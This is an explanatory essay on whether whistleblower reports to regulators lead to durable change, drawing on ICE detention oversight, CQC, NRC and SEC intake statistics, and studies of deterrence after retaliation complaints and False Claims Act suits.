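# Do whistleblower reports to regulators change organisations for good?

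## What is a disclosure to a regulator, and how would lasting change be recognised?

A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing by an organisation where they work or used to work. Several countries have laws that protect whistleblowers, and public authorities rely on their reports because staff see things that visiting inspectors miss. A report works if the organisation stops the practice and does not resume it. Researchers have studied this outcome far less than they have studied why people speak up and how doing so harms them.

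*What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025) gives the definition that most work on the aftermath of reports relies on. In 1985, the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli defined whistleblowing as current or former members of an organisation disclosing illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to "persons or organizations that may be able to effect action". The definition also covers a contractor's staff, such as an agency nurse who tells health inspectors that a care home sedates residents to keep them quiet.

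A disclosure is the report itself. It is internal if the worker makes it to the employer. Ravishankar's *Encouraging Internal Whistleblowing* recounts how Sherron Watkins did this at Enron, setting out the company's problems in a memo to its chief executive. A disclosure is external if it goes to an authority, a legislator or a journalist, as when a guard rings a government hotline about beatings. External disclosures often follow internal ones. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting* describes a typical course in which an organisation punishes or discourages internal reports, the misconduct gets worse, and somebody eventually reports it outside the organisation.

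A regulator is a public body with legal power to inspect, investigate, order or punish. One example is the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG), which oversees the department's work, including immigration detention. It can investigate and make recommendations, but it cannot fine a detention company. A contracted operator is a private organisation that a public body pays to run a service. According to DHS OIG's *ICE's Inspections and Monitoring of Detention Facilities* (2018), Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) held 6,818 people at the end of the 2017 fiscal year in eight centres that private companies owned and ran under contract.

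A disclosure does not have to be correct. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints, asks whether the worker reasonably believed that the information was evidence of, among other things, a broken law, rule or regulation (quoted in CQ Researcher's *Whistleblowers*, 1997). An accurate disclosure can also leave a regulator with nothing to enforce, because Near and Miceli's definition includes immoral practices that no rule forbids.

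### From a report to durable change

Durable change means an improvement in the reported practice that lasts after the investigation, the publicity and any special monitoring have ended. This is hard to achieve, especially for routine abuse, meaning mistreatment that has become part of ordinary practice at a site. Six steps normally lie between the report and durable change. ICE's detention system shows how each can fail, because DHS OIG observed inspections there and checked what followed. These inspections were mostly scheduled, so they show the process a worker's report would enter, not what happened to particular reports.

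1. Receipt. Someone with the power to act has to read the report. In 2017 this worked: hotline complaints and the concerns of immigrant rights groups led to unannounced inspections of five facilities, which DHS OIG's *Concerns about ICE Detainee Treatment and Care at Detention Facilities* (2017) describes. But the private firm that ICE hired for its regular inspections, the Nakamoto Group, had to read only earlier oversight reports before a visit. ICE's own Office of Detention Oversight, which came less often, also collected the complaints about a site. A complaint could therefore sit on file while the more frequent inspector never saw it.

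2. Investigation. Three to five Nakamoto inspectors typically had three days to check about 40 standards, with more than 650 separate elements, and to interview 85 to 100 detainees. Some accepted brief answers from staff or read the written policy instead of looking at conditions. One noted that detainees' files contained the required identity documents without opening the files.

3. Finding. Investigators substantiate a report when they find that evidence supports the reported facts. Abuse in a room with no camera may leave one worker's word against a manager's, and "unsubstantiated" then means only that nobody proved it. Lenient inspectors are another risk. An ICE employee told DHS OIG that the inspections were "very, very, very difficult to fail", a remark that the advocacy group National Immigrant Justice Center's *DHS Investigates its Immigration Detention Inspections System and Concludes*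 picked out.

4. Sanction or order. The body that made the finding may lack the power to punish, and the body with the power may not use it. ICE did not consistently hold facilities accountable for correcting deficiencies.

5. The operator's response. A facility that fails an ICE inspection draws up a corrective action plan. It can carry out the plan, or file it, or go looking for the person who talked. Harm done to a worker because of a disclosure is retaliation, and it can silence the next report.

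6. Persistence. The Office of Detention Oversight inspected thoroughly, but only about once every three years, which DHS OIG judged too seldom to make sure that facilities carried out their corrections. Some deficiencies went unaddressed for years. In 2006 DHS OIG had told ICE to improve its inspections and see that facilities corrected every deficiency; its 2017 visits found problems in some of the same areas.

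If each of the six steps succeeded four times in five, given that the one before it had, only about 26 percent of reports would get through all of them (0.8 to the sixth power). The four-in-five figure is invented, but the arithmetic shows how a system can seem to work well at every step and still change little. A report can also bring change without going through every step. A nervous operator may stop the practice on the day it hears of a complaint, so the lack of a sanction does not prove that nothing changed.

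### Four results that people call "change"

A new policy is the easiest result to produce, and much of what researchers count as a good outcome is of this kind. Edirisinghe and colleagues summarise a study by Smaili and Arroyo of 11 Canadian companies whose accounting frauds had become public. The companies that survived the scandal had stronger internal governance by the third year. This finding concerns rules and board structures, and doesn't show whether anyone committed less fraud. It also covers only the survivors, and some companies in such scandals go bankrupt.

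Replacing a manager or contractor is a more visible change. It may matter a great deal if one person drove the abuse, but if understaffing or a payment formula caused it, that cause remains under the successor, who may also keep most of the workforce.

The third result is fewer recorded incidents, which agencies and operators find easiest to publish. The fourth is less actual harm, with fewer people hit, isolated or left without treatment. Only this last result, if it persists, is lasting change in the practice that the worker reported. The other three are means to it or evidence for it, and each can occur without it.

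Even a real fall in harm at the reported site can be misleading if the operator has moved the practice elsewhere, for instance by transferring the detainees or the guards involved to a centre that no one is watching. Staff may also replace the practice with a similar one. If they stop using the isolation wing but lock people in their ordinary cells for 23 hours a day, the count of isolation placements falls to zero while the detainees are no better off. Both are forms of displacement. To detect it, an investigator has to look at the operator's other sites and at similar practices, as well as the one in the complaint.

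Displacement can also be mistaken for deterrence. Specific deterrence is the fall in the reported kind of misconduct, which some studies measure only at the reported organisation and others across all who engaged in it. General deterrence is the fall in other misconduct, or in misconduct at other organisations, caused by the example or threat of reporting. A study that covers only the reported site would count displacement as specific deterrence.

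### Why recorded incidents mislead

Suppose a detention centre has 100 assaults in the year before a disclosure, and staff record 40 percent of them. The following year, assaults fall to 80. The investigation has made staff more careful about paperwork, so they record 75 percent.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 80 | down 20% |
| Share recorded | 40% | 75% | up 35 points |
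| Recorded incidents | 40 | 60 | up 50% |

The centre has become safer, but its record looks worse. The number of recorded incidents equals the true number multiplied by the share recorded, so the record tracks the true number only while that share stays constant. In this example, any share above 50 percent in the second year would have produced an apparent increase. The error can also go the other way. If assaults rose to 120 and frightened staff recorded only a quarter of them, the record would fall from 40 to 30 and the operator could report an improvement.

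A disclosure is likely to change the share of incidents that get recorded. It brings new forms, new training and outside attention, which increase recording, but it also gives managers a reason to want low numbers.

Falls in US nursing homes show how large the gap between reported and actual events can be. Homes report serious falls themselves, and the government publishes fall rates from those reports so that families can compare homes. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services checked the reports against hospital bills for treating residents and found that homes had left out 43 percent of falls with major injury (HHS OIG, *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, 2025). Homes may have a disincentive to report events that lower their scores, according to the same report. Between July 2022 and June 2023, homes left out nearly 18,400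 of 42,000 such falls, and the unreported share ranged from 21 percent in South Dakota to 64 percent in Washington, DC, according to the advocacy group LTCCC's *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025). A home that went from Washington's reporting rate to South Dakota's would more than double its recorded falls even if the actual number of falls stayed the same.

Inaccurate reporting also occurs outside nursing homes. An earlier check found that home health agencies had not accurately reported 55 percent of major-injury falls, according to webinar slides from LTCCC (2026).

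Both checks relied on a second record, held by someone with no stake in the first. An auditor can use the second record to estimate what share of incidents the first one captured, and then calculate the real total. If 60 assaults were recorded and the share is 75 percent, there were 80. Abuse is harder to check than falls because a slap or a night in isolation usually produces no document outside the building, while a broken hip produces a hospital bill. To detect such abuse, an auditor needs private interviews with residents, camera footage or unannounced visits, and each misses some cases.

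### Two selection problems

Even if change is measured well at each reported site, the choice of sites can mislead. People remember the cases in which a report had some effect. *Time* magazine put Watkins and WorldCom's Cynthia Cooper among its People of the Year for 2002, but an accountant whose memo is ignored does not get that attention. Suppose that five of every 100 reports lead to reform, and that journalists write about four of those five and one of the other 95. A reader of the press would see five cases and an 80 percent success rate, when the true rate is 5 percent. Even a famous report may not lead to reform, since Enron collapsed and left no organisation to improve.

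The other problem, which affects ordinary cases as much as famous ones, is that workers are more likely to report when things are unusually bad, and unusually bad periods tend to end. A care home might average 50 incidents a year, with staff turnover and luck moving the count between 35 and 65. If a worker reports the home in a year with 65 incidents and the next year has 50, the regulator gets credit for a 23 percent drop, even though nobody changed anything. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The usual defence is to collect several years of figures from before the report and to compare the home with similar homes that had an equally bad year but no report. Some accounting researchers have attempted comparisons like this using companies' financial reporting.

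The bias can also make whistleblower reports look less effective than they are. If reports come mainly from homes where abuse is most entrenched, the average home would be a poor comparison, and a report that slowed a steady decline would look like a failure.

### What the research literature covers

Near (1995), in *Effective Whistle-Blowing*, called empirical research on what makes whistleblowers effective at stopping wrongdoing "woefully absent". Judging by the review by Edirisinghe and colleagues thirty years later, not much has changed.

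They searched four databases (JSTOR, Emerald, PsycInfo and ScienceDirect) for peer-reviewed empirical papers in English with whistleblowing as their main subject. After removing duplicates, they had 1,077 papers. They excluded 656 because the journals were not on the Australian Business Deans Council's 2022 list, which ranks 2,680 business and management journals. They excluded another 64 because they were reviews or theory, 152 because whistleblowing was not the main subject or the work was not empirical, and 174 because they did not deal with outcomes. That left 31 papers, and a hand search added three.

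Of the 34 studies, 31 took only the whistleblower's perspective, two took the wrongdoer's, and one took that of other parties such as colleagues. Thirty were cross-sectional, meaning they gathered their data at a single point in time. Researchers can use such a survey to ask people whether things improved, but not to follow an organisation over time. Only four studies were longitudinal, with a time lag of three years according to the review. Twenty of the 34 studies used participants only from the United States.

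The studies also disagree on what "long-term" means. One treats one to three years after the event as long-term, while Smaili and Arroyo's counts everything within three years as short-term. A reform that lapsed after two years would count as a long-term effect under the first definition and a short-term one under the second.

The journal list deserves some suspicion. The reviewers defend it as a guard on quality, which is fair for a review of management research. But it removed 61 percent of the papers, and the published counts don't show how many of those dealt with what follows a report. If they qualified at the same rate as the rest (31 out of 421), the list excluded about 48 relevant studies, more than the review kept. This is a rough guess, and the true number could be much lower.

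The review probably excludes research on care and detention most heavily, because nursing, medical and criminology journals mostly fall outside a business ranking. The choice of databases adds to this gap, since the reviewers did not search the large medical indexes, PubMed and Embase, or the general indexes, Scopus and Web of Science. *Structures and practices of whistleblowing in healthcare* (Järvinen, Suhonen and Wiisak) synthesises the empirical evidence on how healthcare organisations handle reports, though it too describes research from the organisation's perspective as limited. The peer-review requirement excludes all inspector general reports, including those from the DHS OIG on what happened after inspections.

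Jaron Wilde's 2017 study of companies' financial misreporting after employees' complaints bears directly on whether misconduct falls. It is missing from the review's tables and references for a different reason. It appeared in an accounting journal, and the hand search covered management, business ethics, psychology and organisational behaviour.

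## What do regulators do with the reports they receive?

A regulator usually logs a report, checks whether it falls within its powers and decides how urgent it is. It may then investigate, ask the employer for an explanation, pass the report to another authority or keep it as background for a later inspection. Three regulators publish enough figures to show some of these steps: England's Care Quality Commission (CQC), which oversees health and social care; the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and other uses of radioactive material; and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets.

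### Logging, jurisdiction and triage

Regulators differ in what they log as one report and in whose reports they count. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 defines an allegation as an unverified claim of impropriety or inadequacy, which typically contains one to three concerns. The NRC received 261 allegations that year, but not all came from whistleblowers. NRC staff also log their own suspicions of deliberate rule-breaking, and companies use the same channel to report suspected wrongdoing by their own people. Companies supplied 48 percent of the wrongdoing concerns in 2024.

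A logged report can be useful even if it is too vague to investigate. In 2024 an anonymous person at the Quad Cities nuclear plant complained of a "chilled" work environment, the NRC's term for a workplace where people feel discouraged from raising safety concerns. The complaint had too little detail for NRC staff to evaluate, but it still counted towards the plant's 11 allegations from people on site, up from three the year before. The median plant had three, and the NRC looks more closely at a two-reactor plant when its total is more than three times the median. Inspectors who spoke to 179 people at Quad Cities in late 2024 judged the conditions for raising concerns adequate.

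Regulators next check whether they have jurisdiction. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has handed some of its powers over radioactive materials to 39 states, so it forwards concerns about companies that those states license, leaving out the worker's name if asked. The Care Quality Commission (CQC) checks whether a report meets the legal definition of a "qualifying disclosure", which is one that the worker reasonably believes to be in the public interest and to show, for example, a crime, a danger to someone's health or a cover-up. The CQC's *Prescribed persons report 2024/25* (2025) records that workers brought it 21,432 cases in the year to March 2025, and that 16,192 of them met the definition.

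The CQC has no power under its main statute to investigate a worker's concern directly. It uses the information to judge how risky a service is and what to do about it. If a care assistant reports a colleague for hitting residents, the CQC can offer an assessment of the home, which may not come soon, rather than the inquiry into the hitting that the care assistant might reasonably expect.

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) sorts the qualifying disclosures by level of risk. In 4,541 of them, people were at continuing risk of significant abuse or neglect and no other public body yet knew, so the CQC referred them to the local authority, which is responsible for protecting vulnerable adults and children. Another 5,060 described significant abuse or neglect that had ended or that the local authority already knew about. The largest group, 6,251, raised other kinds of concerns. For all three groups,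 the CQC can then use the information in a current or future assessment, bring a planned assessment forward, or ask the provider for specific information.

Triage can also stop a report before any investigator sees it. The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the money it collects in large cases, and people who believe that their tip helped can claim an award. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists several reasons for refusing a claim, including that the person's information never reached enforcement staff. A refusal for this reason doesn't show whether the tip was any good. Some of these tips were presumably worthless, but the intake process may have missed others that were accurate, in cases that the SEC went on to win by other means.

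### Sending the report back to the employer

Regulators often ask the employer to look into a report, because the employer holds the rotas, camera footage and personnel files, can correct a fault the same day, and has the legal duty to run the service properly. A regulator with a few dozen investigators also cannot interview everyone who might know something. The CQC makes such requests to providers, and the NRC asked the operator of the Saint Lucie nuclear plant to respond to some of the concerns the NRC had received about the plant in 2024.

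Asking the organisation for information also carries risks. The people who answer may be the ones the worker complained about, or their friends. They learn from the request that someone has talked, and in a small workplace the details may show who. The NRC doesn't publish allegation counts for most of its smaller licensees, because a company with few staff could more easily work out who had complained.

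A further problem arises when the worker has already reported to the employer. Annakin (2011), a former investigator for the New South Wales Ombudsman, studied Australian public servants who took disclosures to outside bodies such as ombudsmen, auditors-general and corruption commissions in *In the public interest or out of desperation?*. Like many whistleblowers, they went outside only after departments they had trusted let them down. The outside bodies still relied on the departments' integrity, much as they did when a member of the public complained. A referral back therefore returned the matter to the organisation that had already failed to act.

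Annakin concluded that the outside bodies were not achieving the aims of whistleblower laws in Queensland, New South Wales and Western Australia. One aim was that authorities deal properly with disclosures, which she links to putting the wrongdoing right. She blamed tight resources and flaws in the laws, especially the test of what counts as "public interest", but gave much of the responsibility to the bodies themselves, which had not developed ways of working that suited whistleblowers. Her conclusion is about the system as a whole, so we can't use it to work out what share of disclosures led to a remedy.

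Annakin's data came from a large project described in *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (Brown, 2008). Its main survey had 7,663 respondents in 118 public agencies. A more detailed survey went to people in 15 agencies who had reported wrongdoing between July 2002 and June 2004. Those people volunteered, and someone with a grievance about how a case ended may be keener to take part than someone whose complaint led to a quiet fix, which could make the outcomes look worse than they were. However, several of the watchdogs under study were partners in the project, so a hostile research design is unlikely to explain the result. Annakin also used accounts from the watchdogs' own case-handlers to balance those of the whistleblowers.

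Not every referral to the employer is a mistake. If a worker reports expired training certificates, the employer can check and the regulator can ask to see the new ones. But if a worker reports that a manager orders beatings, the employer's answer is close to worthless unless the regulator tests it against evidence the manager doesn't control.

### What an investigation finds depends on whom it asks

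The Saint Lucie investigation worked, but it could easily have missed the problem. Allegations from people on site rose from four in 2023 to 20 in 2024. Ten concerns that year were about a chilling effect. Most concerns at the plant involved the operations department, which runs the reactors.

In June 2024 an NRC team finished a routine inspection that included interviews with 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection. It concluded that workers felt free to raise concerns, although most of the 12 hesitated to use the company's own programme for doing so. A separate team, led by a specialist in safety culture, evaluated the operations department and interviewed about 75 people. It found that senior managers' behaviour had created a chilled environment, and that most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern to their superiors. If the NRC had held only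 the 12 interviews, it would have had grounds to call the complaints unsubstantiated.

NRC inspectors then returned to review the operator's corrective actions in December 2024. In March 2025 they interviewed 29 people, mostly from operations, and found no new safety culture problems. Most reports get less follow-up than this, but it covers only about nine months, during which the plant knew that the NRC was watching. The NRC confirmed the problem at Saint Lucie in 2024 without taking the usual formal step, a public "chilling effect letter" that holds the company to fixing its work environment. It issued no such letters to anyone that year.

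### How many reports in 1,000 reach each stage

The three regulators' counts can be put on a common scale, though they count different things. A dash means the regulator has no such stage or that its annual report on disclosures gives no count for it.

| Stage | CQC: worker cases, 2024/25 | NRC: reactor concerns, 2020–2024 | SEC: tips, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
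| Met the legal test | 756 | – | – |
| Led to some "regulatory action" | 740 | – | – |
| Urgent referral to local authority | 212 | – | – |
| Substantiated | – | about 220 | – |
| Earned the whistleblower an award | – | – | about 2 |

The CQC took action on 740 qualifying disclosures, or 98 percent, but its definition of "action" includes using the information in some future assessment. This makes its figure the least meaningful of the regulators' figures, although it looks the most impressive. The CQC doesn't count how many assessments it brought forward, how many confirmed what the worker had said, or how many services improved. It says that the urgent cases enabled it to fulfil its objective of protecting people, but its evidence is that it acted on them, which doesn't show whether anyone was safer.

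The NRC goes further and decides whether each concern is true. Over the five years, it substantiated about 22 percent of concerns about reactors and about 47 percent of those about other users of radioactive material. The rates for 2024 were lower, at 18 and 39 percent, but some of that year's materials cases were still open. These totals include companies' reports about their own staff. Companies have often investigated before they report, so the rate for workers' reports alone may well be lower.

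It is harder to trace what happens after the NRC substantiates an allegation. The NRC lists, site by site, the substantiated allegations from outside the agency that led it to respond, for example by citing a violation or issuing an order. Several allegations may share one response, so adding up the list would overstate how often the NRC acted. *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the NRC's investigators opened 90 cases and closed 98 in the 2025 fiscal year. According to the firm's *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026), the agency took 71 "escalated" enforcement actions, its more serious kind, in calendar year 2025 and 73 in 2024. Dividing the 73 actions by the 261 allegations would not show how often allegations lead to sanctions, because inspectors also find violations without any whistleblower,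 and a case may end in a different year from the one in which it began.

The SEC's figure of two in 1,000 needs even more care. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025 and made awards to 48 people. Two individuals sent about 12,000 of the tips, and without those the rate is about three in 1,000. Most of the people who received awards had sent their tips in earlier years. The SEC can also make awards only where it wins more than $1 million in sanctions, so a tip that stopped a small fraud would not be counted. Among people whose claims the SEC finally decided that year, 48 received awards and 275 did not, a success rate of roughly one in seven. The annual report does not give the number of tips that led anyone to open an investigation.

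The two prolific tipsters also distort the trend. Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program* reports 12,322 tips in fiscal 2022, 18,354 in 2023 and 24,980 in 2024, but the same two people sent nearly 7,000 of the 2023 tips and over 14,000 of the 2024 ones. Without them, the count was about 11,000 in both years, then rose to about 15,000 in 2025. The real growth therefore came later and was smaller than in the headline totals.

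The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026 (SEC, 2026), down from 784 in 2023 (National Law Review, *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*, 2026), even though tips rose from about 18,000 to about 26,000 over the same period. The SEC's leaders present the smaller number of cases as a deliberate choice to concentrate on serious violations. What happens to a tip depends heavily on what the agency's leaders want to pursue. Whistleblower awards, however, rose from about $60 million in 2025 to more than $158 million, shared by 65 people, in 2026.

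### Do whistleblowers make enforcement tougher?

Few reports end in enforcement, but there is evidence that the penalties are harsher when a whistleblower is involved. Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, used US government records of employees' allegations to compare enforcement actions with and without a whistleblower, across the full set of actions for financial misrepresentation. Whistleblower involvement was associated with larger monetary penalties for the companies and employees involved, and longer prison sentences for guilty executives. Regulators also began enforcement proceedings sooner in these cases.

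Insiders may make a case stronger by bringing documents and explanations, but the association between whistleblowers and larger penalties would also appear if whistleblowers changed nothing and were just more common in serious cases. Suppose there are 100 frauds, 20 large and 80 small. Every large fraud costs the company $50 million in penalties and every small one $5 million, whoever reports it. Large frauds have more witnesses, so 12 of the 20 have a whistleblower, compared with 8 of the 80 small ones.

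| | Large frauds | Small frauds | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a whistleblower | 12 | 8 | $32 million |
| Without | 8 | 72 | $9.5 million |

Penalties are more than three times as high in the whistleblower cases, although in this invented example no whistleblower affected any penalty. Researchers can deal with the problem by comparing frauds of similar size, but they can only adjust for traits that someone has measured. It is harder to measure how blatant a fraud was or how good the paper trail was, and a blatant fraud with a good paper trail would attract whistleblowers and lead to a quick case and heavy penalties. A simple comparison could also understate what insiders contribute, if regulators depend on them mainly in complicated cases that they would otherwise lose.

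The comparison is also limited to enforcement actions. It leaves out tips that led to none, so it cannot show how likely a report is to produce one.

The SEC's award decisions are narrower evidence, but they bear more directly on whether tips lead to successful cases. Before it pays a whistleblower, the agency has to decide that the person's information led to the successful case. In one matter from fiscal 2025, a tip prompted the SEC to open an investigation and alerted its staff to a possible ongoing fraud. In another, the whistleblower identified key witnesses and documents and helped staff prepare subpoenas. The programme picked these examples to advertise itself, though the underlying decisions are formal and the agency refuses far more claims than it grants. The whistleblower in the subpoena case got nothing, because the SEC had not collected any money by the time of the final order.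 An order to pay does not ensure payment, and neither the order nor the payment is evidence that the company now behaves differently.

### Letting the whistleblower sue

Under the US False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the federal government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of what the court recovers, an arrangement called *qui tam*. In *Noise Reduction*, Casey and Niblett give the example of the cyclist Floyd Landis, who in June 2010 sued Lance Armstrong and others for taking sponsorship money from the US Postal Service while falsely promising that there was no doping. The case stayed under seal while the Department of Justice investigated, and in February 2013 the department joined it and took over. If the department had declined, Landis could have continued alone. An SEC whistleblower cannot do this, because the SEC decides whether to bring a case.

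Casey and Niblett are unconvinced by a common argument for private suits, which is that agencies may be too short of money, or too close to the industries they oversee, to pursue good tips. They argue that the same complaint would apply to everything agencies do, so it does not explain why whistleblower cases deserve special treatment. They instead defend private suits on the basis of the cost of suing.

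A whistleblower usually knows better than the agency how good the evidence is. Sending a tip costs little, so people with weak information send tips too, and the agency has to spend time sorting the strong tips from the weak. A failed lawsuit costs the whistleblower money. Suppose a winner receives R, a loser pays C, and the whistleblower thinks the chance of winning is p. Suing is worthwhile only if p × R is greater than (1 − p) × C, so p must exceed C ÷ (R + C). With an award of $2 million and a loss of $200,000, the threshold is about 9 percent. Someone with a 60 percent chance sues, and someone with a 5 percent chance does not. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, because people's own choices sort the strong claims from the weak. If the cost falls to zero, both people come forward.

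Casey and Niblett conclude from this that larger rewards can make enforcement worse. If the award in the example rises to $5 million, the threshold drops below 4 percent, so the person with the 5 percent chance now sues as well. The additional weak cases take up time that strong ones need, and actual fraudsters are less likely to be punished.

The SEC's experience fits their worry about tips that take little effort to send, since two people sent it 12,000 in a year. It can bar someone who files three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025, but it does so at the award stage, long after staff have had to deal with the tips. The number of tips may grow further. Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, reports that whistleblowers' lawyers see artificial intelligence causing a surge of tips, some of which may eventually make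 compelling cases.

False Claims Act suits succeed much more often than tips earn awards. Casey and Niblett cite figures from the legal scholar David Kwok showing that, by September 2009, the government had joined 1,134 cases and won a settlement or judgment in 1,076 of them (95 percent). Of the 3,920 cases it had not joined, 239 had succeeded (6 percent). Out of every 1,000 suits, the government joined about 224, and about 260 succeeded.

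This is weak support for the screening argument. A suit that wins any money counts as a success, while an SEC award requires sanctions of more than $1 million. Lawyers also turn away many clients before a suit is filed, and no figures count those refusals. The rates of 95 and 6 percent don't show that the government's help wins cases either, because the government can look at the evidence first and join the suits it expects to win. Most suits that went ahead without the government failed, which suggests that either the cost of suing had not kept weak claims out or good claims were failing for lack of support.

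The model also assumes that whistleblowers make a rational financial calculation and don't mind risk. Casey and Niblett acknowledge that some act from conscience or revenge, and that a vengeful person may sue on poor evidence regardless of cost. For staff in care homes and detention centres, the assumption about risk is the bigger problem. A possible loss of $200,000 might not deter a finance director with a 30 percent chance of winning, but it would deter almost any care assistant with the same chance. The cost would therefore screen out people who lack savings as well as those who lack evidence. The Act also covers only wrongs against the government, usually involving its money. An operator that billed for nurses it never employed fits that description well. A guard's violence against detainees is harder to translate into a sum that the operator owes, even if the worker who reports it has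 video.

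## Does misconduct fall after a report, and for how long?

Two US studies found that misconduct fell after whistleblowers came forward. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) found that companies misreported less for at least two years after an employee's complaint. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) estimated that four groups of successful lawsuits saved the government $18.9 billion over five years. Both studies concern financial misconduct, so they are only indirect evidence on the abuse of detainees or residents.

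### Companies accused of retaliation

Wilde, who also worked on the study of penalties by Call and colleagues, used complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Besides workplace safety, OSHA handles complaints from employees who believe their company punished them for reporting wrongdoing. Wilde identified 317 large, publicly traded companies that had faced such a complaint between 2003 and 2010, according to Newswise's *Whistleblowers make a difference*. He compared them with similar control firms that had no whistleblower complaint that he knew of.

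He looked at financial misreporting and tax aggressiveness. A company misreports if, for example, it books next year's sale this year to make its profits look larger. It is tax-aggressive if it pursues savings that test the limits of tax law. After the complaints, the accused companies had fewer accounting irregularities and less aggressive tax practices than the control firms.

Control firms are needed because conduct can improve everywhere at once. Suppose, using invented figures, that 12 in every 100 accused companies misreported before the complaint and 8 in 100 afterwards, while the rate among control firms fell from 10 to 9 in 100. The accused companies improved by four points and the control firms by one, leaving three points to attribute to the complaint. A new accounting rule might explain the one-point fall common to both groups. The falls Wilde found were statistically significant,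 which means chance alone would rarely produce them, although a statistically significant fall can still be small.

The improvement lasted for at least two years after the year of the complaint, but Wilde's result does not cover later years. His explanation gives some reason to fear that misconduct will return. According to Newswise, he says a complaint puts managers on notice because they know the SEC or another agency may now look at them more closely. Managers who behave well for that reason can relax once they no longer expect scrutiny. A company that had rebuilt its accounting controls might stay honest for much longer, but after two years it would look the same as a company whose managers only feared scrutiny.

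Companies entered the sample because an employee alleged retaliation, whether or not anyone investigated their accounts. Some of these employees may have been wrong about the retaliation or the original misconduct. Companies that had done nothing wrong had little to improve, so including them would shrink the average fall. *New Study Finds That Whistleblowers Deter Corporate Malfeasance*, a post by the whistleblower team at the law firm Constantine Cannon, overstates the role of investigations when it describes the fall as following "investigations prompted by whistleblower reports".

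The sample also leaves out every company that treated its whistleblower well. POGO's *Whistleblowing linked to decrease in financial misconduct*, from a US watchdog group, points out that Wilde could not include employees who never filed a retaliation claim, or whistleblowing that outsiders could not observe. A company that corrected its books after its accountant raised a concern would not be among the 317. It might be one of the control firms, which would make whistleblowing look less effective than it is.

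Other biases could exaggerate the effect. Unusually bad years tend to be followed by better ones anyway, and some accounting tricks reverse later. A company that books a sale early has one fewer to report the next year, so its accounts can start to look cautious even if it hasn't reformed. Comparing accused companies with control firms reduces these problems if the control firms were misreporting to a similar degree and are similar in size and industry.

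### How a whistleblower sues for the government

Leder-Luis studied suits under the False Claims Act, the law Floyd Landis used against Lance Armstrong. Congress gave the Act its modern form in 1986. The Act applies to any false claim for payment from the federal government, but 55 percent of the whistleblower suits Leder-Luis counted concerned healthcare.

The seal on a new suit hides it from both the defendant and the public while the government decides whether to join. Judge Willett (2026) explains in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* that the seal lasts 60 days and that a court can extend it.

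The government can recover up to three times the amount of the false claims, and the whistleblower gets 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government joins the case and 25 to 30 percent if it does not. An operator that overbilled by $10 million could owe $30 million, and the whistleblower would receive $4.5 million to $7.5 million of that if the government joined the case.

Most whistleblowers get much less, or nothing. Among 3,269 healthcare suits that ended in a settlement or dismissal, 35.7 percent recovered money. The median settlement was $1.5 million, and the median payment to the whistleblower was about $250,000. A few very large cases raised the average settlement to $22.7 million. Half of the suits took longer than 964 days, about two years and eight months.

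The reward depends on what the government has already lost, not on the future losses that the suit prevents. Leder-Luis gives the example of a small fraud that would continue forever. Stopping it would be valuable to the government, but the recovery might be too small to interest a lawyer. A whistleblower also gains by waiting while the losses mount, although this is risky because the Act favours whoever files first.

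### Medicare spending after four groups of lawsuits

Leder-Luis studied what lawsuits prevent in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for people over 65 and disabled people. He had almost every bill that hospitals sent to Medicare between 1999 and 2016. He also collected 325 Justice Department press releases about Medicare and whistleblowers, found 170 potential cases that he could in theory link to the bills, and sorted them into 54 groups by the conduct the whistleblowers alleged. He then analysed the four groups that had settlements above $100 million and were identifiable in the data.

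One group concerned hospitals that manipulated their cost figures to collect "outlier" payments, which are supplements for unusually expensive patients. Another concerned Botox's manufacturer, Allergan, which allegedly promoted the drug for headaches before regulators had approved that use and told doctors to bill Medicare under the codes for approved uses. In the kyphoplasty group, a company that sold equipment for this spinal procedure allegedly encouraged hospitals to keep patients overnight, because Medicare paid $6,000 to $11,000 for a stay and only $500 to $2,000 for an outpatient visit. The last group concerned hospitals that admitted patients who needed only observation or outpatient care.

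| Group | First suit | Settlements | Estimated saving over five years | Saving per settlement dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier payments | 2002 | $923 million | $17.5 billion | $18.92 |
| Botox | 2007 | $600 million | –$41.7 million | –$0.07 |
| Kyphoplasty | 2005 | $214.2 million | $281.1 million | $1.31 |
| Unnecessary admissions | 2004 | $172.3 million | $1.2 billion | $7.09 |
| All four | | $1.91 billion | $18.9 billion | $9.90 |

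Leder-Luis calls these savings specific deterrence. They are the fall in the kind of spending the whistleblowers identified, minus any rise in spending on substitutes. For the outlier, Botox and kyphoplasty groups, he counted spending by all providers, including those nobody had sued, but for the admissions group he counted only spending by the hospitals that settled. None of the figures includes general deterrence.

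Leder-Luis calculated the saving for each month after the first suit as what Medicare would have spent without the suit minus what it actually spent. He then added up the monthly savings, discounting later ones at 10 percent a year, so a dollar saved at the end of the fifth year counts for a little over 60 cents. He counted no savings after that.

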